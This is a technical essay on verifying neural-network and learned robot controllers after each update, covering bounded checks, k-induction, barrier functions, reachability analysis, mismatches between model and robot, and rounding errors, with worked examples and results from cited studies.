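New gains and weights are harder to deal with because they replace the old runs with different ones. An engineer can get a similar saving by checking a whole range of values at once. For the line-following cart, no gain between 0.9 and 1 takes the cart further than 1.16 from the line, so the whole range passes at depth 14. If later rounds of learning produce 0.93 and then 0.97, the loading program only has to confirm that each lies in the range. Checking a range is harder than checking a single value because the gain K is unknown, but the solver does it only once.

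In principle, a check can also cover ranges of a neural network's weights. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool, NNV, whose latest version handles changes to weights. But a round of training usually changes all the weights. If all 483 of the Turtlebot controller's parameters can vary at once, the bounds will probably be too loose to prove much unless each parameter's range is very narrow.

Solvers can also speed up a single check by reusing work between depths. When a user raises the depth from 11 to 12, the formula keeps its old copies of Step and adds one more. The solver can therefore keep whatever it derived from the old copies, for example that with a gain of 1.1 the cart can be beyond 2 at step 11 only if it starts above 1.008. The gain appears in every copy of Step, so that fact no longer applies once learning changes the gain to 1.07, and this reuse does little to speed up the next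 check.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that verifies an updated network by starting from the splits that were useful in the old network's proof. It recalculates all the bounds for the new weights, so the new proof is as sound as one made from scratch. On average, the tool was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. These gains help, but they are small compared with the factor of 181 between the two obstacle-avoiding robots.

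The easiest way to save time is to look for a failure before attempting a proof. CORA simulates random runs first on most tasks. In one ARCH-COMP task, where an aircraft must avoid another by climbing or descending, it found a failure in each of five versions in less than a tenth of a second. A gate can also keep the counterexamples from earlier rounds and replay them on every new set of parameters. If an old failure returns, the gate can reject the parameters at once and run the full search only on candidates that pass the replay.

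### Overnight, between trials and on board

An overnight check has perhaps ten hours. In that time, CORA could check the standard obstacle-avoiding network 87 times, or the robustly trained one almost 16,000 times. A robot that learns by day and loads new parameters each morning has time for any task in the ARCH-COMP table, although more time does not help with a task that ends in "unknown". Ten hours would not be enough for many of the Turtlebot's full-cycle checks, which reached their 12-hour limit.

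There may be five minutes for a check between two trials, while someone resets the robot. The cruise control and quadcopter checks fit easily within that time, as does an ACAS Xu query with its limit of 116 seconds, but the check of the standard obstacle-avoiding network does not. At this scale, a tool's startup time also matters. It ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in VNN-COMP. Most entrants there used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card, which few small robots carry.

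An onboard check has to keep up with the robot's control loop, and the search may be the smallest part of the delay. *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project that used a standard model checker, SPIN, to plan overtaking for a simulated car. The search took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging data with the simulator took about three seconds. At 25 metres per second, a car would travel about half a metre during the search and about 75 metres during the compilation and data exchange.

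The researchers built a small model checker into the code of a real wheeled robot, which looks for obstacles about every 200 milliseconds. The robot's model has only 15 states and covers up to three manoeuvres in a row, each of them a 90-degree turn or a stretch straight ahead. The laser scan determines which states are free of obstacles. The program then checks the claim that no safe sequence exists, and if the claim is false, the counterexample is a plan that the robot can follow. The 2023 work reports planning in "near real-time". *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) extends the method and reports that it runs in real time on a low-powered device.

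The on-board checker picks the next few moves in the scene in front of the robot, and it assumes that obstacles stand still and that sensor errors stay within known bounds. A gate has to cover every scene in the model, so these results are no evidence that a robot could verify a neural network policy while driving. They do suggest that a gate could save time by compiling the model once and changing only the learned numbers. Rebuilding the whole model for each new gain could easily take longer than the search.

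### The hours that people spend

Formal verification is known for taking years of expert work. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

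Part of this saving should carry over to robots. A language model can draft the equations of a closed-loop model, translate a written rule into a formula and look for contradictions between the two, all of which now fall under M and P. It can also help build the verifier. Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,108 queries to the winner's 3,164.

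The rest of M is harder to automate because a program's source code already specifies what the program does, but a floor or a motor has no equivalent. Someone has to measure how far the cart rolls after the brakes engage, on the tiles where it will work, and decide how fast a person might step in front of it. A proof about a software library also lasts until a programmer edits the code, but a learning robot changes its parameters every round, so its gate depends on a solver that can repeat the search without help.

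A small, separate program checks each of Claude's proofs, so the engineer does not have to trust how Claude arrived at them. Network verifiers seldom produce proofs that can be checked this way, so the engineer usually has to trust that the verifier is free of bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs of a pass as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers supply them, an engineer can run two verifiers that share no code and load the parameters only if both report a pass, which roughly doubles the computer time.

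## What does a pass prove beyond the checked number of steps?

On its own, a bounded pass proves nothing about step k + 1. It proves that if the model starts in one of the listed states and is subject only to allowed disturbances, it cannot reach a bad state at any step from 0 to k. The line-following cart with a gain of 1.1 passes at depth 13 and breaks its limit at step 14.

The cart's controller acts ten times a second, so a check of 13 steps covers the first 1.3 seconds. If the cart follows lines for five minutes at a time, each session has 3,000 steps, and the check covers the first 0.4% of them.

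A greater depth catches more bad gains, but never all of them. A gain of 1.07 passes at depth 16, but at step 17 the cart is 2.07 from the line, beyond its limit of 2. With a gain of 1.001, the cart takes more than 1,000 steps to exceed that limit. Every gain above 1 makes the swings grow, so whatever depth the engineer picks, some gain just above 1 will pass and then fail later.

A pass also doesn't show that the robot can still avoid a violation after step k. The cart that brakes in front of a wall passed at depth 4, although by then it could no longer avoid hitting the wall. An engineer who plans to switch the robot off after k steps therefore has to include the stopping motion in the model.

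Some tools have more than one bound. STLmc, the model checker for hybrid automata by Yu and colleagues, takes a time limit, a limit on the number of discrete steps and a robustness threshold, and a pass holds only within all three. If a controller acts ten times a second, a limit of 20 discrete steps covers about two seconds, even if the user sets the time limit to ten seconds.

### When a bounded pass is enough

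A bounded pass is enough if the task always ends within k steps. Suppose an arm places a part in four seconds, or 40 control steps, and then locks its brakes. A check to depth 40 covers the whole movement if a timer outside the learned policy enforces the four-second limit. Without the timer, a slow policy could still be moving at step 41, which the check does not cover.

A pass can also hold for all time because the search never depended on where the run began, as with the Turtlebot's collision checks.

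A pass also covers later steps if the robot always returns to a starting state that the check has covered. Suppose learning has set the cart's gain to 0.5. A cart that starts at rest at offset x then has offsets 0.5x, 0, −0.25x and −0.25x over the next four steps. The last two are equal, so the cart is at rest again, at a quarter of its original distance from the line. This is one of the listed starting states, so the same result covers the next four steps, and every four after those. A pass at depth 4 therefore proves that this cart never breaks its limit.

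With a gain of 0.6, the cart does not come exactly to rest. The engineer can instead consider every start in which the present and previous offsets both lie between −1 and 1. From any of these, the cart stays within 1.6 of the line and is back in the same set after three steps. The solver must also prove this return, because seeing the robot return in a few trials would not be enough. It does this by searching for a run that starts in the set and ends outside it, and finding none.

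A pass can prove safety beyond the checked steps even if the robot never returns to the same place, provided that each new stretch of its route is the same relative to the robot. *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (2019) gives the example of a fixed-wing aircraft whose route consists of similar segments. In coordinates that move and turn with the route, every segment is the same problem, so checking one segment proves safety for unbounded time. This requires the obstacles to be in the same position relative to each segment. If a building stood beside only the third segment, that segment would need a separate check.

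### Why finite models have a sufficient depth

If a model has finitely many states, a pass at a large enough depth proves the property for runs of any length. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, call such a depth a completeness threshold. When the property is that no bad state can be reached, checking n − 1 steps is enough for a model with n states. The shortest run to a bad state never visits the same state twice, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter, so it has at most n − 1 steps.

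A pass holds for runs of any length once the check reaches a threshold number of steps, which can be much lower than the number of states. For a safety property, the check needs only enough steps to reach every reachable state by its shortest path from a starting state. For a liveness property, it needs as many steps as the longest path that visits no state twice. In a model with 100 states where each state can lead directly to any other, a safety property needs 1 step and a liveness property may need 99.

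These thresholds are often too large or too hard to calculate. If a computer stores the cart's two offsets as 32-bit numbers, the model has 2^64 states, and the simple limit of n − 1 steps corresponds to about 58 billion years of driving. A lower threshold may exist, but Clarke and colleagues show that finding the lowest one is at least as hard as the original problem, because it is zero for a safe model and the length of the shortest counterexample for an unsafe one. They also show that the threshold can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Since solving the formula can take time exponential in its length, the total time can be doubly exponential, which is worse than for older kinds of model checking.

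A hybrid automaton has real-valued quantities and therefore infinitely many states. A run can reach a new state at every step, so counting states doesn't limit how many steps must be checked. For the cart, the shortest counterexample grows without limit as the gain approaches 1 from above, so no single depth is enough for every gain that learning might produce.

Each gain has a sufficient depth, but in general no algorithm can calculate it. If one could, a single bounded check to that depth would decide whether a bad state is reachable. No algorithm can always decide this, even for some kinds of hybrid automaton whose bounded checks always finish. Some models may still have an obvious sufficient depth, such as five steps for the braking cart.

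### Induction over several steps

k-induction proves a safety property for all time with two solver queries, neither of which needs a completeness threshold. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, developed such methods for finite models. De Moura, Rueß and Sorea, in *Bounded Model Checking and Induction*, extended the idea to models with infinitely many states. The solver has to establish two things:

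- **Base case:** the first k states of every run are safe.
- **Inductive step:** any k safe states in a row, wherever they begin, are always followed by another safe state.

The base case is an ordinary bounded check. The inductive step leaves out the condition Init, so it covers stretches that start anywhere in a run. If both pass, no run can reach a bad state, because the first bad state would have to come right after k safe states, and the inductive step rules that out.

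For the cart with a gain of 0.5, call a state safe if the present and previous offsets both lie within 2 of the line. With k = 1, the solver looks for a safe state followed by an unsafe one. It finds a cart that was at −2 and is now at 2, because the next offset is

2 − 0.5 × (−2) = 3

Plain induction therefore fails, although this cart is safe. The cart starts at rest within 1 of the line and never reaches that state. The inductive step still considers the state because it assumes only that the state is safe.

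With k = 2, the solver assumes two safe states in a row, which excludes the pair −2 and 2 because an offset of 3 follows it. Writing out two steps gives

x(t+2) = x(t+1) − 0.5x(t) = 0.5x(t) − 0.5x(t−1)

Since x(t) and x(t−1) both lie within 2, each term on the right is at most 1 in absolute value, so x(t+2) also lies within 2, and the inductive step succeeds. The base case also holds, because a cart that starts at rest within 1 of the line is within 0.5 of it one step later. The cart therefore stays within 2 of the line for any number of steps.

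The same calculation works for other gains. For any gain K, the offset two steps later is

x(t+2) = (1 − K)x(t) − Kx(t−1)

If the gain K is between 0 and 1, the absolute values of the two weights add up to 1, so the result stays within 2. This one proof covers every gain from 0 to 1. Every gain above 1 eventually fails, so the proof leaves out no safe gains above that range.

If the inductive step fails, the parameters may still be safe. The user can raise k and try again, but Clarke and colleagues note that in the worst case k must be as large as the completeness threshold. The user can also add a condition that rules out the false counterexample. De Moura and colleagues generate such conditions from failed proofs. For the cart, plain induction (k = 1) succeeds once we require that the next offset, x − 0.5p, also lies within 2. *Boosting k‑Induction with Continuously‑Refined Invariants*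 says such extra conditions are essential in software verification, and describes running a program that looks for them alongside the k-induction proof.

### whiRL 2.0

The original whiRL could find violations in systems controlled by neural networks, but it could prove properties only for short runs. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. At each k, the tool first runs a bounded check. If that finds no violation, it tries an inductive proof, and if the proof fails, it raises k by one. It stops when it finds a counterexample or a proof, or runs out of time.

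whiRL 2.0 also applies the idea to liveness properties. Suppose Aurora, the controller that sets how fast a computer sends data, should eventually slow down while the network is losing data. The tool looks for k steps in a row, starting from any state with heavy loss, in which Aurora never slows down. If there are none, Aurora must slow down at least once in every k such steps. This is more useful than the original property because it sets a deadline.

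| System and requirement | k | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora eventually sends faster in excellent conditions | 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora eventually slows down under heavy loss | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve does not choose the highest video quality on a slow connection | 1 | About 20 minutes |

The original study did not resolve whether the requirement about heavy loss holds beyond k = 8. An inductive proof at k = 5 showed that it holds for runs of any length. The proof for Pensieve assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

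The result in the first row conflicts with the original study, which reported that what appears to be the same requirement was violated at k = 2. An incorrectly encoded property may explain the conflict. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a rival tool, attributes an error in whiRL's Aurora results to such a property and reports that whiRL's authors confirmed the mistake.

These systems are also easier to verify than most robots. Successive inputs to Aurora overlap almost entirely, which greatly reduces the combinations the solver must consider. Its network is small too, yet k = 5 took hours on a desktop computer. For a robot that needs 10 or 20 steps of history, an inductive proof could easily be impractical.

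### Invariants and barrier functions

The extra condition on the cart produced an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the model never leaves. If an invariant contains no bad state, the model is safe for all time. Checking a proposed invariant takes only one copy of Step, so the formula does not grow with the length of the run. Finding an invariant is harder, and Amir and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do it in general.

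whiRL 2.0 helps the user search. The user picks a quantity, such as how sharply Aurora might cut its rate in excellent conditions, and the tool repeatedly halves the range of possible limits until it finds the tightest one it can prove. This took a few seconds. The researchers then trained several copies of Aurora on the same data to similar average rewards. In some copies, the point at which Aurora failed to slow down depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements of congestion. In others, it depended on their absolute size. An invariant for one set of learned parameters may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the rewards match.

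A barrier function is another way to describe a set that the model never leaves. It assigns each state a number that is low for starting states and high for bad ones, and that never rises from one step to the next. For the cart with a gain of 0.5, this function works:

B(x, p) = x² − xp + 0.5p²

At the start p equals x, so B is 0.5x², which is at most 0.5. Substituting the next state, (x − 0.5p, x), into B shows that B halves at every step, so it never exceeds 0.5. In a bad state, the cart is more than 2 from the line, and B is more than 2 whatever p is. The cart therefore never reaches a bad state.

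With a gain of K, the corresponding function has K in place of 0.5, and its value is multiplied by K at each step. For K = 1.1 the value grows by 10% a step, so the swings widen. Engineers seldom find such a simple formula for a robot with a neural network policy. Manganaris and colleagues describe research in which a second neural network learns the barrier function. The second network may be wrong, so a solver still has to check that the learned function meets the conditions everywhere.

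A variant allows for random errors in what the robot senses. Suppose B is never negative, starts at no more than ε, is at least 1 in every bad state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most ε. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) loosens the last condition, as k-induction does. B may rise by up to c on average in a single step, as long as its average is no higher after k steps than before them. For k = 2, the probability of reaching a bad state is at most ε over all even steps and ε + c over all odd steps, so it is at most 2ε + c overall. If ε is 0.01 and c is 0.02, the robot has at least a 96% chance of staying safe forever.

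*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks whose weights each have a probability distribution instead of a single value. It computes sets of weights and proves that the policy is safe for all time with weights from such a set. A gate could use one of these sets as it would the cart's range of gains, accepting new weights inside it without another search.

### Reachable sets that close on themselves

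A program can sometimes find an invariant by calculating which states the robot can reach. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) begin with the set of starting states and compute an over-approximation of the states that the model can reach after one step, then two, and so on. If the newest set lies inside the earlier ones, the model can never leave those sets, and if none of them contains a bad state, the policy is safe for all time.

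Whether this works depends largely on the shape of the sets. In one task, a policy controls a car that follows another travelling at 28 metres per second. Rectangular sets bound each car's position separately, not the distance between them, so they falsely include a collision. Octagonal sets bound the distance, but they also bound how far along the road the cars are. Because the cars keep moving, each set lies further along than the last, and the calculation never ends. Bacci and colleagues designed a shape that bounds the distance but not the absolute position, and with it the sets closed.

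The networks had two layers of 64 units, or 32 for the bouncing ball. The program had five minutes for each policy.

| Task | Policies proved safe | Average depth when the sets closed | Depth as time in the model | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing (rectangles) | 11 of 11 | 237 | 23.7 s | 40 s |
| Follow a car, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 467 | 46.7 s | 171 s |
| Follow a car, sensor error up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 22.6 s | 124 s |
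| Balance a pole, 1,000 decisions a second | 4 of 6 | 27 | 0.03 s | 67 s |
| Balance a pole, 50 decisions a second | 3 of 6 | 100 | 2 s | 174 s |

The method Bacci and colleagues use cannot prove a policy unsafe. It either finds a proof of safety, gives an inconclusive answer or runs out of time. The drop from 20 proofs to 5 under sensor error doesn't establish a loss of safety, though they interpret it as one, because some of the 17 policies without a proof may also be safe.

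The proofs for the pole show that it stays within 12 degrees of upright, but they don't limit how far the cart below it can roll. A policy with a proof could still run the cart off the end of a real track. All these models also use discrete time steps, so even a proof for all time doesn't cover the motion between two control steps.

*Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, also considers random faults, in which motors sometimes ignore a command or carry it out twice. For these faults, the method calculates a probability of failure instead of looking for an invariant, so its result again covers only a fixed number of steps. Often no useful guarantee for all time exists in such cases. If the chance of a fault causing an accident is one in a million at every step, a robot that takes ten steps a second has about a 58%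 chance of an accident within a day.

### Proving the motion once and the network after each update

Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, objects that tools for checking a neural network in a closed loop only cover a finite time. Mitsch argues that although the user could in theory choose a longer time, in practice the over-approximation grows until the guarantee covers seconds at most, which means little for a flight of several hours. The seven-second proof for the racing car fits this description. Bacci and colleagues' proofs partly answer the objection because they have no time limit, but they cover only simple tasks with a few state variables.

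Mitsch proposes to keep the network out of the long-term proof. An engineer writes a control envelope, a rule for which actions are acceptable in which situations. A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a logical argument, establishes that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe for all time. A network verifier then searches for any input on which a single call of the network breaks the rule. A 2024 method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer divides the work this way, and Mitsch cites it as a major step towards practical tools.

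The two-unit network that drives a robot towards a wall shows how this works. A suitable envelope is that the robot must always advance by less than its distance d from the wall. Any controller that obeys this rule leaves some distance after every step, so the robot never touches the wall. The original network breaks the rule for distances from 2 to 4 metres. At 3 metres, for example, it advances by 4. Suppose another round of learning halves the two output weights:

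advance = max(0, d − 1) − max(0, d − 3)

The robot now stays put within 1 metre of the wall, advances by d − 1 between 1 and 3 metres, and advances by 2 beyond that. Each advance is less than d, so checking one call of the network is enough to prove the new policy safe for any number of steps. After the next round of learning, only this short check has to run again, because the argument about the envelope does not depend on the weights.

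An envelope check can reject safe policies. If the robot always starts between 5 and 5.9 metres from the wall, the original network never takes it to a distance between 2 and 4 metres, and the robot stops in time. A closed-loop check would accept that policy, but the envelope check rejects it because of what it would do at distances the robot never reaches.

### Trusting the checker's code

Mitsch also objects that the results of closed-loop tools depend on a large amount of code being correct. Replaying a counterexample can show that it is wrong, but a pass provides nothing to replay. A proof for all time relies on the same code as a proof for 13 steps, so it is open to the same objection.

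A solver can make its result easier to check by also producing a certificate, a record from which a much simpler program can confirm that no solution exists. For the inductive step with a gain of 0.5, the solver reports that x(t+2) cannot exceed 2. Its certificate could consist of two multipliers, 0.5 for the condition x(t) ≤ 2 and 0.5 for the condition −x(t−1) ≤ 2. The checking program multiplies each condition by its number and adds the results:

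0.5x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) ≤ 2

The left side is x(t+2), which confirms the result. The checking program only has to multiply and add, and it doesn't matter how the solver found the numbers. Whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution, there are multipliers that show the contradiction.

A certificate for a ReLU network also needs a list of multipliers for every combination of "off" and "on" ReLUs the solver considered, plus a check that no combination is missing, so certificates for hard problems can be very large. If the model contains sines or differential equations, the checking program also has to confirm the bounds the solver used for them. An invariant or a barrier function is a more compact certificate, because a second solver can check its conditions over a single step without repeating the search that found it.

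Mitsch's approach reduces the trusted code differently. The theorem prover handles the argument about motion, but the result still depends on the network verifier for the remaining call, so a certificate would be useful for that call too.

No certificate can show that the formula expresses the right property. The confirmed mistake in the Aurora results was in the encoding of the property, so a flawless solver would not have prevented it. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* recommends a short, readable language for writing properties, and its tool can pass the same query to several verifiers. The readable language directly addresses encoding mistakes, but verifiers that all receive the same wrong formula should all return the same wrong result.

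## What if the model differs from the robot?

A pass applies to the robot only if the model includes everything the robot does. The engineer who writes the model specifies how strongly the motors respond, what the sensors report and what people nearby may do, and any of these assumptions can be wrong.

The line-following cart shows that even a small error in the model can matter. Its model is x(t+1) = x(t) − K x(t−1). The cart starts at rest, at most 1 from the line, and must stay within 2 of it. If learning sets K to 0.9, the swings die out in the model and the cart passes the check at every depth. The table shows how a physical cart with this gain, starting 1 from the line, would behave if it differed from the model in one respect.

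| Difference from the model | What the cart does |
|---|---|
| None | Settles on the line and is never more than 1 from it |
| The motor responds 25% more strongly | Is 2.29 from the line at step 11 |
| The sensor reading arrives two steps late instead of one | Is 2.07 from the line at step 7 |
| The sensor freezes at its first reading | Is 2.60 from the line at step 4 |
| Someone knocks the cart 1.2 further out at step 3 | Is 2.09 from the line at step 3 |
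| The controller stores K in quarters, so 0.9 becomes 1 | Swings 1 to each side forever, within the limit |

A sensor that reads every offset 25% too high has the same effect as the stronger motor, because the controller multiplies the reading by the gain.

Delays are easy to overlook because a command and its effect look simultaneous to a person watching. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a car brake whose hydraulic unit takes 0.14 seconds to respond. If the cart's steering had the same lag, each correction would come one to two steps later than its model assumes.

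A model can also leave out rare actions by people nearby. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a network that learned to drive among other cars. To expose it to worst-case behaviour more often, the researchers gave a car a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round of training. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. If the model had let the other cars brake only gently, the check would have missed any failure that depends on a hard stop.

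### A motor of uncertain strength

An engineer can expose the motor problem before deployment by giving the model a range of strengths instead of one number. If tests put the motor's strength m between 0.75 and 1.25 times its nominal value, the model becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − m K x(t−1), with 0.75 ≤ m ≤ 1.25

The solver can now choose m as well as the starting offset. For K = 0.9, it can choose m = 1.25, which makes the effective gain 1.125, and return the run that reaches 2.29 at step 11. The gate then rejects K = 0.9 before the cart moves.

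The engineer also has to decide whether m stays constant during a run. If it does, the formula is no longer linear, as when K is unknown. If m may change at every step, the engineer only needs to require that each correction lie between 0.75K and 1.25K times the old reading, which is a linear condition for each sign of the reading. This version over-approximates a motor of constant strength and also covers one that weakens as it heats up.

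A gain of 0.8 is safe for all time, even if the strength changes at every step, because the effective gain g = mK never exceeds 1. The proof uses the set of states in which the present offset x, the previous offset p and the difference x − p all lie between −1 and 1. A cart that starts at rest is in this set because its difference is 0. The next offset, x − gp, lies between x and x − p, so it is also between −1 and 1. The new previous offset, x, and the new difference, −gp, are within the same limits. The cart therefore never leaves the set.

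The wider model makes the gate reject some good parameters. With the exact motor, every gain from 0 to 1 is safe for all time, but with the range, only gains up to 0.8 are. If this cart's motor has its nominal strength, the gate rejects a fifth of the safe gains. If the range went up to 1.5, it would reject a third.

Checking a range of values for one quantity protects only against errors in that quantity. Even with a nominal motor, one extra step of delay leaves the cart 2.15 from the line at step 8 when the gain is 0.8.

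An error of 25% is not extreme. Lützow and colleagues ran eight tests on one brake disk and one set of pads, at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces, and fitted the same equations to each test separately. The parameter that governs how the pressure responds to a command ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. When they fitted a single set of parameters to six of the tests together, the mean squared error for pressure was more than seven times the largest error of the six separate fits, so no single set described the brake well in all conditions.

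### The racing car's laser

Ivanov and colleagues proved racing-car controllers safe, but laser reflections made some of them crash on the real car. The worst one, trained with DDPG, crashed in all ten runs when the hallway's reflective surfaces were exposed, but was safe in nine of ten when most of those surfaces were covered.

The model used geometry to calculate which wall each laser ray hit and how far away that wall was, given the car's position and heading and the ray's angle. It did not account for rays that bounce off a shiny wall and seem to have hit nothing.

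The model also ignored the car's sideways slip, because most verification tools could not handle the arctangent in the slip formula. The researchers saw no significant loss of accuracy from this at the car's low speed. Their simplified equations of motion were good enough, and the crashes came from the sensor model.

To test this explanation, they returned to the simulator and deleted five rays at random around the corner, as in the scans recorded before real crashes. The table compares the results for four controllers.

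| Controller | Proof | Safe simulated runs with missing rays | Safe real runs in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer | Yes | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer | No | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units per layer | Yes | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer | Yes | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulated faults predicted the real results much better than the proofs did. All four controllers crashed in some simulated runs, so a check using a better model, one that allowed for missing rays, would have had to reject them all.

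Checking the controller against a model with missing laser rays would have taken a lot of computation. Each affected ray could return either its true distance or open space, so five affected rays would multiply the number of cases by 32 at every control step. Analyzing the motion and the laser already took about 90% of the verification time, and analyzing the network took the other 10%. A gate that used the better model might also have rejected every controller, because Ivanov and colleagues could not train one that coped with the missing rays.

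A designer can limit this risk by making the checked part of the software depend on only a few sensors. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a small verified module with its own safety sensors could override a much larger policy. A physical Stretch 2 robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the module and a collision rate of 27.8% without it. Drift in the robot's estimate of its position made the robot miss more targets than in simulation, but did not affect the module. The guarantee still requires well-calibrated safety sensors. With only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the module could be as high as 15%.

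### Two comparisons from 2026

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, applied the same check in simulation and on a physical robot. For each state along a route, they calculated bounds on the actions the network could choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then tested whether any of nine actions within those bounds would cause a collision during the next control interval. They acknowledge that this is much weaker than a closed-loop proof.

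| | Simulation | Physical Jackal robot, 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that passed the check | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Collisions became several times as common (first row), but the check's result did not change (second row), so the check missed whatever caused the extra collisions. He and colleagues read the second row as evidence that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world, which is hard to accept given the increase in collisions. They mention sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands. The check cannot detect a delay because it looks only one interval ahead and assumes commands take effect immediately.

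Cao and colleagues flew two kinds of quadrotor policy that had passed a statistical check in simulation. One was a neural network alone. The other added a network's output to that of a fixed controller they had designed from an approximate model of the drone. The combined policy did better in a detailed simulation with the manufacturer's own model, but on the physical drone it crashed at both 50 and 100 commands a second, while the network alone completed the course. They blame the fixed controller's dependence on a model that did not match the drone.

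The training and checks included random errors of about 5% in the sensors and 1% in the motors, which averaged zero. A random error may push the robot one way at one step and the other way at the next, so much of it cancels out, but a motor that is always too strong pushes the robot too far at every correction. Adding random noise is therefore a poor substitute for training and checking with a range of motor strengths.

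### Rounding in the controller's arithmetic

Many small controllers use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units. Suppose the cart's controller measures offsets in tenths and rounds each correction to the nearest tenth. At an offset of 0.4, a gain of 0.9 gives a correction of 0.36, which the controller rounds to 0.4. So for small offsets, the controller behaves as if its gain were 1. If the cart starts at rest at 0.4, it enters what engineers call a limit cycle. Its offsets run 0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4 and then repeat forever, although in the exact model the cart settles on the line.

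Overflow is more dangerous. An eight-bit number in units of 1/64 can hold values from −2 to about 1.98. At an offset of 1.9, a gain of 1.1 gives a correction of 2.09, which is out of range. On many processors the number wraps around to −1.91, and the cart steers away from the line at nearly full strength.

Bounded model checkers can search for such faults in the controller's code. In *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers*, Bessa, Abreu and colleagues (2014) looked for overflows, limit cycles and missed deadlines in controllers that balance a ball on a tilting beam. They report that the method could find errors more effectively than traditional simulation tools. A simulation follows one sequence of inputs at a time, so it can miss a limit cycle that appears only from a few starting values.

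The tool DSVerifier automates bounded model checking of digital controllers. *Bounded Model Checking of State-Space Digital Systems* (2016) explains that DSVerifier first writes the controller as a C program. It then rounds the controller's numbers to the user's chosen format and makes every calculation follow that format. Finally, an existing bounded model checker for C, either CBMC or ESBMC, translates the program into a formula for a SAT or SMT solver. *Verifying Digital Systems with MATLAB* (2017) adds that DSVerifier can check a controller together with a model of the machine it controls, for instability, limit cycles and excessive rounding error. A gate could run this check on each new gain, but the model of the machine would still need a range for anything uncertain, such as the motor's strength.

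Rounding is harder to predict in a neural network because it depends on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software libraries. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that rounding can invalidate a proof about a network. Network verifiers aim to bound the output that a network would have with perfect arithmetic, but a robot computes a rounded output. To deceive verifiers, the researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the result matters most to someone who accepts parameters from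 a source they do not trust. For other networks, a safety margin much larger than the rounding error is a reasonable precaution.

Compressing a network after checking it changes the network much more than rounding a sum does. Cao and colleagues avoided compression by training networks of 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes, which were small enough to fit on a microcontroller.

### Models learned from data

If nobody can write accurate equations for a robot, a program can learn them from recorded motion. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu present VELM, which searches for short formulas of arithmetic, sines and cosines that predict the next state from the present state and action. They chose formulas over a neural network because over-approximation errors build up quickly when a tool analyses a network over many steps.

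The learned formula f is never exact, so VELM surrounds its prediction with a margin of error:

F(s, a) = f(s, a) + [−ε, ε]

ε is the largest error that f makes on the recorded data. VELM then over-approximates the set of states that the model can reach during the whole task. To make this feasible, it checks a simpler controller that imitates the network, and uses the result to restrict what the network may do. In simulated tasks, VELM had far fewer safety violations during learning than earlier methods.

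The value of ε depends on the amount of data. If the transitions are independent and come from the same conditions, the chance that the next one has a larger error than each of the 999 before it is one in 1,000. Over a run of 200 steps, the chance of leaving the model at least once is then about 18%. The proof doesn't cover these departures, though most of them may be harmless. VELM also needs data before it has a model, so its first policy explores without protection. On a physical robot, someone would have to collect that first data safely by other means.

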